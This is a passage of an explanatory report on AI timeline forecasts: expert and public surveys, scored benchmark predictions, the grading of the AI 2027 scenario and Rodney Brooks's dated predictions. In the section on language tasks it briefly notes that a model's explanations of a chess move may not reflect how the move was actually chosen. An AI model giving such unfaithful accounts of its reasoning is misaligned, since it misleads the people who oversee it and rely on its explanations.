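AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labor. It puts this question and the HLMI question to separate groups of respondents, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post summarising the results. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about occupations.

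In every survey, respondents expected the automation of all occupations more than half a century after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It should come no later, because jobs consist of tasks. An accountant, for example, checks receipts, prepares tax returns and explains the results to clients. Machines that can do every task can do all of these, and the same goes for every other job.

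| Survey | 50% year for every task (HLMI) | 50% year for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same thing is described in another way. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it here, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem much further off than thinking about "every task". Some respondents may also have considered physical work only if the question was about occupations, or have given the date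 when employers would actually replace people, although they were told not to.

The AI researchers most often named computing and mathematics as the last jobs to be automated, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. Many apparently thought that work like their own would be among the hardest to automate.

The forecasts also depend on how the question is phrased. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's combined answer was 17 years (2040) and the second group's was 34 years (2057). AI Impacts weights both groups equally, since nobody knows which phrasing produces better forecasts.

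AI Impacts averages the curves it fits to respondents' answers, but there are other ways to combine them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data, giving equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations. He found that the median expert gave full automation, in either sense, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This sounds very different from the "50% by 2047" figure that comes from the same survey.

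Part of the difference comes from including the occupations question, and part from using the median expert instead of an average. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. The higher estimates raise the average well above the median, and opinions this far apart can't be represented by a single year.

The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any one date, because AI Impacts used the same wording and the same two formats each time. In 2023, even the format that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years, which was shorter than the combined estimate from both formats in 2022. Researchers' expectations moved earlier, but the survey can't show whether their shared view is closer to 2042 or to 2098.

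### Scoring the language tasks

The forecasts for narrower tasks are more informative about language than those for HLMI or full automation, and some of the forecast dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and four colleagues, reported the 2016 results, including the year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks. Five of these tasks test whether a machine can use language for a purpose.

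AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". That makes it easier to prove a forecast too late than too early. A successful demonstration shows that the task was feasible by that date, and perhaps a year earlier, but the lack of one may mean that no laboratory has tried.

| Task | 50% year in the 2016 survey | First credible demonstration | Result by late 2026 |
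|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages | 2024 | About 2023, with GPT-4 (disputed) | About right, or slightly late |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2024 | None generally accepted (disputed) | Early, unless it is feasible and nobody has shown it |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT in November 2022 or GPT-4 in March 2023 | Late by at least three years |
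| Explain a machine's moves in a game to a layperson | 2026 | Language models from 2023 onwards (disputed) | Depends on whether the explanation must be true |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | None confirmed | Not yet due |

The essay is the clearest case. It had to earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors, and a language model can pass the detectors because it writes new text. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take for college credit and which includes essays. A strict judge might reject the essays ChatGPT wrote in November 2022 because they contained factual errors, but both dates are years before 2026.

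*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists writing this essay and answering easily searchable questions better than an expert among the milestones that experts wrongly expected to take years. It presents them as part of a persistent pattern of researchers underestimating progress. Telephone banking does not fit that pattern, although the essay does.

Translation is harder to date because the forecast covered most kinds of text in most widely spoken languages. In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system matched human translators on Chinese news articles, a much narrower test, but other researchers found that readers still preferred human translations when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences. By 2023, GPT-4 could translate stories, letters and technical text between many languages. The comparison was with a fluent amateur, not a professional, so 2023 is a reasonable date, though a year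 or two earlier or later is also defensible.

For telephone banking, the machine had to handle unusual requests, such as explaining part of the bank's website, without annoying customers more than human operators do. A convincing demonstration would give a machine and human staff the same variety of calls and compare the results. Current models can probably hold most of the conversations. But a bank also needs the system to change the right account and send cards to the right address every time, and assistants still struggle to be that reliable.

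The milestone about games required an explanation that feels concise and complete to a layperson. A language model can easily provide one for a chess move, but the explanation may not describe how the chess program chose the move. The milestone may therefore have been met as worded even if the explanations are false. In 2023 AI Impacts asked separately whether users would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for its choices by 2028, and about 61% of respondents considered this unlikely or very unlikely.

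Researchers' forecasts changed most for writing a bestselling novel. The 2023 survey asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 39 tasks, and researchers put only six of them more than ten years away. Those six were mostly mathematics and research tasks, plus wiring a house. The novel was not among them, so its date had moved from 2049 to 2033 at the latest. Reaching the bestseller list also depends on publicity, a known name and readers' willingness to buy a book by a machine. A model could write a good enough novel that never becomes a bestseller, or a person could publish a model's novel without saying that a model wrote it.

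In the 2023 survey, the other four tasks also had a 50% date of 2033 or earlier. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later by 2023, although HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. The later dates are partly a result of the method, because the fitted curve starts at the date of the survey. A task that respondents in 2016 expected by 2019 was therefore bound to get a later date in 2023, even if respondents in 2023 thought machines could already do it. AI Impacts kept such tasks on the list whether or not it considered them achieved.

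A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a better test is whether about half of a forecaster's events happen by their 50% dates. Four of these five tasks had 50% dates of 2026 or earlier. Two of the four happened in time, if GPT-4's translations count, and the other two are disputed. Between half and all of the four therefore happened by their dates, which suggests that the 2016 respondents were either well calibrated or gave dates that were somewhat too late.

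Four tasks are far too few to distinguish between those possibilities, especially since language models made both successes, the essays and the translations, possible. If the development of language models had stalled in 2019, both forecasts might have failed.

### What the public expected

Members of the public have often named earlier dates than experts. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The public gave a 50% chance that such machines would exist by 2026.

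That standard is lower than the one AI Impacts uses, because it covers "almost all" tasks instead of all, compares machines with the median person, and does not require them to be cheaper. But the tasks still include nursing, plumbing and construction, so machines had not met it by late 2026. The public's midpoint was therefore too early, though it is not yet known by how much.

The answers may also be a weaker guide to expectations than they seem. Respondents estimated the chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 2038 and 2068, and the median answer for 2028 was 54%. The 2026 date comes from a curve fitted to those answers. Some people choose a number near 50% when they don't know, and a respondent who did that for 2028 would appear to expect human-level machines within ten years.

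In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked experts and non-experts when AI would match humans, using Müller and Bostrom's lower standard, which covers most human professions instead of every task. The AI experts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and readers who answered a survey attached to a news article about AI gave a 50% chance by 2039. These readers were probably more interested in AI than most people, so they may not represent the wider public.

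More recent evidence, however, suggests that the public expects less progress than experts do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists with those of the general public. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of its questions. Many of those questions concern specific outcomes within a few years, such as how much of people's work AI will assist. Someone may expect machines to match humans within ten years and still doubt that their own office will change much by 2030.

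### The long-range forecasts of 2026

FRI asked its experts about AGI again in April and May 2026. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Here AGI means a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

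Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. If the two medians describe the same typical expert, she gives only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Her overall estimate would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, some years after 2050, so quoting "2050" without the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

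In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in about 21 months. A year later, they expected it in about 25 months, in August 2028. The later date may reflect a loss of confidence, but such forecasts also move back as time passes without the event happening.

A straight line between the 25% and 50% dates in the July 2025 forecast puts about 36% of the probability before late July 2026. If no qualifying system has appeared by then, a forecaster who has learned nothing else should remove that 36% and move the 50% date to the midpoint of the remaining 64%, around the middle of 2029. The community's actual 50% date was almost a year earlier, so its forecasters seem to have become more confident that such a system would appear soon, even though their 50% date had moved later since July 2025. This calculation is rough, partly because different people may have made the two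 forecasts.

Metaculus' stricter question, about the "first general AI system", adds a long adversarial Turing test and the physical task of assembling a model car. In July 2026, the forecast for this question was October 2032. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for general AI had fallen from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, so forecasts there also moved much earlier after ChatGPT, then changed little by 2026.

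| Forecasters | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| American public, 2018 | Machines beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | 2026 |
| Walsh's readers, 2017 | Computers do most professions as well as a typical human | 2039 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | The same | 2061 |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
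| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four specified tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a stricter set of tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |

Definitions explain some of these differences. A system could pass Metaculus's four tests without being able to run a shop, so it makes sense that the Metaculus date comes first. The definitions also treat cost differently. A machine that does a lawyer's work perfectly for twice a lawyer's fee would meet FRI's definition but not the one AI Impacts uses.

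But definitions cannot explain why FRI's experts gave a date eight years later than AI Impacts' respondents, even before allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. A machine that beats human workers at every task, including physical ones, should also beat professionals at desk work, so FRI's event should come first or at the same time. The two groups must hold different beliefs, or the questions must have led them to express their beliefs differently. FRI's panel includes economists as well as computer scientists, and its question depends on most panellists agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen years after someone builds it. FRI also reports a median, while AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves.

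For the same reason, subtracting one of these dates from another doesn't measure how much opinion has changed. In 2017 Walsh's AI experts gave a date of 2061, and in 2024 AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042, but the second group was forecasting a much harder event. If both had answered the same question, the difference would probably have been larger than 19 years.

By October 2026, some researchers thought that AGI already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median forecast therefore falls between about 2029 and 2031. Just over half thought that AGI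 would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be representative, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the AI Impacts surveys.

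## Forecasts of benchmark scores that have been scored, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores are much easier to check than forecasts of human-level machines, which may take decades to settle. They also leave less room for argument than the surveys' language tasks, where people could disagree about whether a machine could do them. On an agreed day, somebody looks up the best published result and compares it with the probabilities that forecasters gave beforehand. Several groups have organised such forecasts since 2021, and their results show how far off skilled forecasters were and in which direction.

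### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a machine learning group at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, test language models. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions, without answer choices. The best systems at the time scored 44% on MMLU and 6.9% on MATH. The creators of MATH had written that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would probably need better algorithms.

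Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

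A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in 2025, a figure Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The best score almost reached that level three years early.

The timing of one result made the miss on MATH look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, which Google published on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters were still wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of this size, regardless of when it came.

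The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried hard enough, since the average prize was about $20 per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, which let him check both explanations. Even with better pay and no limit on ranges, Samotsvety had given about a 75% chance that the MATH record would still be below 50.3% in 2026, a score it reached in 2022.

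The next round of forecasts, for June 2023, was more accurate. By then the record was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter set by GPT-4. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compares these results with several groups' forecasts, including his own from July 2022. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than not, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

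Steinhardt graded his own forecasts, but he had published his reasons in advance, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because companies would build larger general-purpose models, and they did. For MATH, he had listed most of the improvements that researchers later made, but he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data as well.

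Sarma and colleagues cite the 2023 article as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, with results in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". That phrase describes only the first Hypermind round. Steinhardt concluded in 2023 that the AI experts had done "pretty well", and better than the generalists, although he had thought the opposite a year earlier. He suspected that experts are more careful when they write down probabilities than when they talk informally.

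Even the outcomes of these questions depended on their detailed rules. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH, far above the record of two months earlier, but the score did not count because the rules prohibited calculators. A system that can run code can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, without the reasoning the problems are meant to test.

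### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), started in the summer of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also runs the expert panel on AI, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and to try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 FRI could score 38 of the 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

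| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| The QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The olympiad question is the easiest to score because its outcome is yes or no. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the experts' Brier score is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

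The other three probabilities need more careful interpretation, because a benchmark question has many possible answers and forecasters divide their probability among them. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of around 85% and assigns probabilities to ranges ten points wide. She might give 40% to the range from 80 to 90 and 20% to the range above it. If the result is 91%, she gave the correct range only a 20% chance, although her central guess was six points off. Narrower ranges would make that probability even lower for the same error.

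According to Steinhardt's article, the AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%. That was at most 20 points too low, since the maximum score is 100%, while Hypermind's forecast for 2022 was 38 points too low. The experts underestimated the score but were roughly right that machines would soon master the benchmark.

The superforecasters' initial forecasts were much worse. In the tournament's first stage, they gave a 95% chance that the MATH record in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva had reached 50.3% around the time they answered, and many of them seem to have missed it. They raised their forecasts after arguing with the experts and reading about Steinhardt's first results. One participant wrote that he took those results as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

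QuALITY is the benchmark closest to language understanding, since it consists of multiple-choice questions about passages thousands of words long. Both groups' forecasts were most accurate on this benchmark. They were more surprised by how quickly machines learned mathematics.

Participants may have forecast low scores partly because they did not expect companies to spend so much on computing power for training. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' answers implied that spending on training would grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the growth at 34% to 91%. The superforecasters also expected slower improvement in training methods. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the cost of the most expensive training run passed their 2024 forecast before that year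 was over.

### Why simple rules beat people

FRI also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule, though both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. The median of all participants' forecasts did much better than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

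Many of the tournament's questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and predicting "no change" is nearly always right on such questions. The same rule would have done very badly on the AI questions. In August 2021 it would have forecast 6.9% on MATH for June 2022, even further off than the forecast of 12.7%. Anyone who was certain in 2022 that no machine would reach olympiad gold by 2025 would have a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

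Extending a trend works better for benchmarks, but only if the forecaster chooses the right kind of curve. The MATH record rose from 50.3% in 2022 to 69.6% in 2023. A straight line through those two points gives 88.9% for 2024 and 108.2% for 2025, which is impossible. A better method is to extend the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong), which rose from about 1.01 to 2.29, a factor of 2.26. Multiplying by the same factor each year gives 84% for 2024 and 92% for 2025. However, two points are weak evidence of a trend, and in 2021 a forecaster had no trend to extend because only a few models had been tested.

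The tournament's climate questions tell against the idea that forecasters are simply cautious about technology. Both groups expected far more progress than there was.

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

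A forecaster who assumes that most technologies improve at a moderate pace will underestimate progress in the fast ones and overestimate it in the slow ones, without any general bias in either direction. The subject experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate. They were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which helps explain why the two groups' accuracy over all 38 questions was almost identical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calls this "overall performance parity".

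Forecasters did not always underestimate AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. The underestimates in Steinhardt's contest and the XPT came from the years when language models improved fastest on exams, so they may be typical of that period rather than of AI forecasts in general.

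FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the risks they saw by 2100, so short-range accuracy was also a poor guide to whose long-range views are right. The next big set of questions falls due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### AI 2027 and its pace

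*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to have predicted progress earlier than it came. It describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The scenario gives no probabilities to score, and with so many specific events, it was bound to get some wrong.

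The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario by pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A prediction gets 1 if the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. The report puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Nearly half of the 15 predictions are about computing power, so the report averages within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

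*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. One of the graders later said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and that the valuation was about on track.

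A forecast's grade can depend heavily on which version of the forecast is used. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

The prediction that matters most to the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project graded it as behind pace, mainly because its starting estimate had been too high. METR later found in a randomised trial that experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had not known this when it wrote the scenario, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. Its other evidence was a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a median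 doubling of their coding speed. A forecast of this kind is hard to score because people disagree even about the current value.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events set in January 2027 would happen around December 2027, because the 21 months between publication and January 2027 would become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65). The same calculation moves the end of the scenario from December 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected a further delay because companies cannot keep increasing their computing power and staff so quickly.

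Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up well. It predicted that companies would advertise assistants that could order a burrito, that few people would use them, and that coding agents would be impressive but unreliable. Other forecasters were much less accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and grades it as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Each of these famous math problems carries a $1 million prize. None of the models solved one, so his Brier score for this forecast is 0.36.

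### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress that year. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so as a group they expected faster progress than almost anyone else in this report. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

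| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

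Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The results for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified make the forecasters look slightly better than they were, because OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model (24% and 71.7%) while the survey was still open. Even so, these forecasts were far more accurate than those of 2021. People who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better or worse than the rest. Two people can both predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if they disagree about what the scores mean.

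Errors in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the overestimate of its scores. Epoch AI doubted this, since earlier checks had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. Those are about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%. The forecast of 88% and *AI 2027*'s 85% were both higher than that.

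The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, and most of it comes from the weapons question. Many respondents had argued that a model would need to invent a truly new threat to get the higher weapons rating, but a model could also meet OpenAI's criteria by giving substantial help to a person with basic training.

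The survey respondents' forecasts of AI's wider effects were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, from August 2024, which does not explain the whole error. Even if revenue had tripled in a year from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

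### Can machines beat the forecasters?

FRI's expert panel has also forecast when AI will become better than people at forecasting. ForecastBench, a benchmark that FRI runs, gives models questions about future events and compares their Brier scores with those of superforecasters from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median forecasts for when AI would overtake the superforecasters. The superforecasters said 2028, the other experts 2030 and the public 2033. The superforecasters gave the earliest date, although they had expected the least of AI in the XPT.

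In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample. Superforecasters did better, with a score of 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the 0.020 gap in a year and a quarter. The institute estimated that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

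The 2026 results are close to that estimate. *The copier line* reports FRI's view that they fit a tie better than a clear win for AI, because the margins of error overlap. If a clear win follows in 2027, all three of the panel's medians will have been too late, though the superforecasters' by only a year. *The copier line* also questions what a tie would mean, because for some questions ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast. Of 527 entries, 437 did significantly worse than that price. A model could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions without adding any information to the market price.

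Other short-range forecasts may be impossible to score. In a typical run of the model behind *AI 2027*, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, far above the 16-hour limit of METR's current tasks.

### Why scores came early and effects came late

Forecasts of exam scores in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too late, while Gartner's forecasts for voice assistants and several of *AI 2027*'s for the wider world were too early. One reason is that a benchmark record needs only one success. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of a breakthrough this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Forecasters who think about a typical laboratory will expect the record to stand. An effect on everyday life usually needs many things to go right. If a bank must complete five independent steps to automate its calls, each with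 an 80% chance of success this year, the chance that it completes them all is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Forecasters who see that each step is likely will expect the change too soon.

Benchmarks also attract work that raises models' scores, because they have clear answers and give quick feedback, and because companies advertise the results. Households and offices are not designed for models to practise on. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's tasks are much cleaner than real research, in which people work on millions of lines of code and do many things at once.

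Revenue is hard to fit to this explanation, since it is an effect on the wider world and it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. But revenue can grow without every step succeeding for every customer, which makes it more like a benchmark record than the automation of a whole occupation. A company can earn billions from programmers and a few large firms while most offices work as before, and it can also sell subscriptions to people who only want to try the product.

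Who made the forecasts matters at least as much as what they were about. The superforecasters of 2022 expected slower progress on MATH than occurred, and the *AI 2027* team expected faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred, although both were predicting scores on the same general kind of test. The superforecasters had mostly built their record on politics and economics, where big changes are rare, while the *AI 2027* team was writing about a world in which AI speeds up its own development. To tell whether the errors come from the forecaster or the subject, the same people would have to forecast both scores and real-world effects over the same period. The AI Digest's survey comes closest, and its respondents slightly underestimated scores, greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, which fits neither explanation well.

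## Sceptics' dated forecasts and the bets against AGI by 2029

Several critics of AI hype have also published dated forecasts, which readers can judge by the same standards as those of Kurzweil or the *AI 2027* team. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has kept the most thorough record. On 1 January 2018 he posted predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. Brooks (2021) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that he was reacting to "an immense amount of hype", which had people expecting truck-driving jobs to disappear at any moment.

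### Brooks's list

Brooks attached one of three labels to almost every date:

- NET, for "no earlier than", means that the event will not happen before that year.
- BY means that it will happen by that year.
- NIML, for "not in my lifetime", means that it will not happen before 2050.

When an entry has both a NET and a BY date, Brooks expects the event between the two. The table lists the entries most relevant to language and general intelligence, with their grades from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

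| Entry | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right; language models in 2023 |
| The press and researchers stop treating the Turing test as a valid measure of progress | NET 2022 | Right; it has happened |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not easily fall into repeated patterns, as a lab demonstration | NET 2023 | Half achieved in 2023 |
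| The same agent in general use | 2025 | Too early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

The conversational agent is the best test of his judgement about language. At the start of 2024 he considered half of it achieved, because people could talk to ChatGPT aloud and it did not repeat itself in obvious ways. But ChatGPT remembered only the current conversation. Two years later he wrote "I was too optimistic". He thought such an agent would still need some form of episodic memory (a record of particular past events) and probably a way to keep updating the model.

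A more lenient grader could have credited him with the 2025 date. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and his entry had specified "long term context", not a model that learns from experience. His stricter reading is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

He was more generous to himself on the other two settled entries. He counted language models as the next big thing "beyond" deep learning, though his own account of how they work makes clear that they are a form of it. He correctly predicted that researchers had already published the key idea, and he admits that he had no idea it would be language models. Jones and Bergen published their Turing test study in a leading scientific journal in 2026, though newspapers may have lost interest in the test.

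### Why a "no earlier than" date is easier to satisfy

Of the 20 dates in Brooks's AI table, 13 are NET dates and only five are BY dates. A NET date is wrong only if the event comes early, so it is right even if the event never happens. If a technology has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, someone who says it won't arrive in the next ten years has an 82% chance of being right, while someone who says it will has an 18% chance, even though neither knows more than the other.

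Brooks's forecasts can be graded correct even when they were much too optimistic, because many of them give only the earliest date for an event. In 2018 he predicted that people on Mars would use previously landed cargo no earlier than (NET) 2032, and that a permanent colony would exist NET 2036. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) calls these forecasts "wildly optimistic" but still expects them to be marked "not wrong". He also predicted a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks NET 2028. By mid-2026 he had seen so little progress that he marked this forecast correct 18 months early, though he said he had been far too hopeful about research funding.

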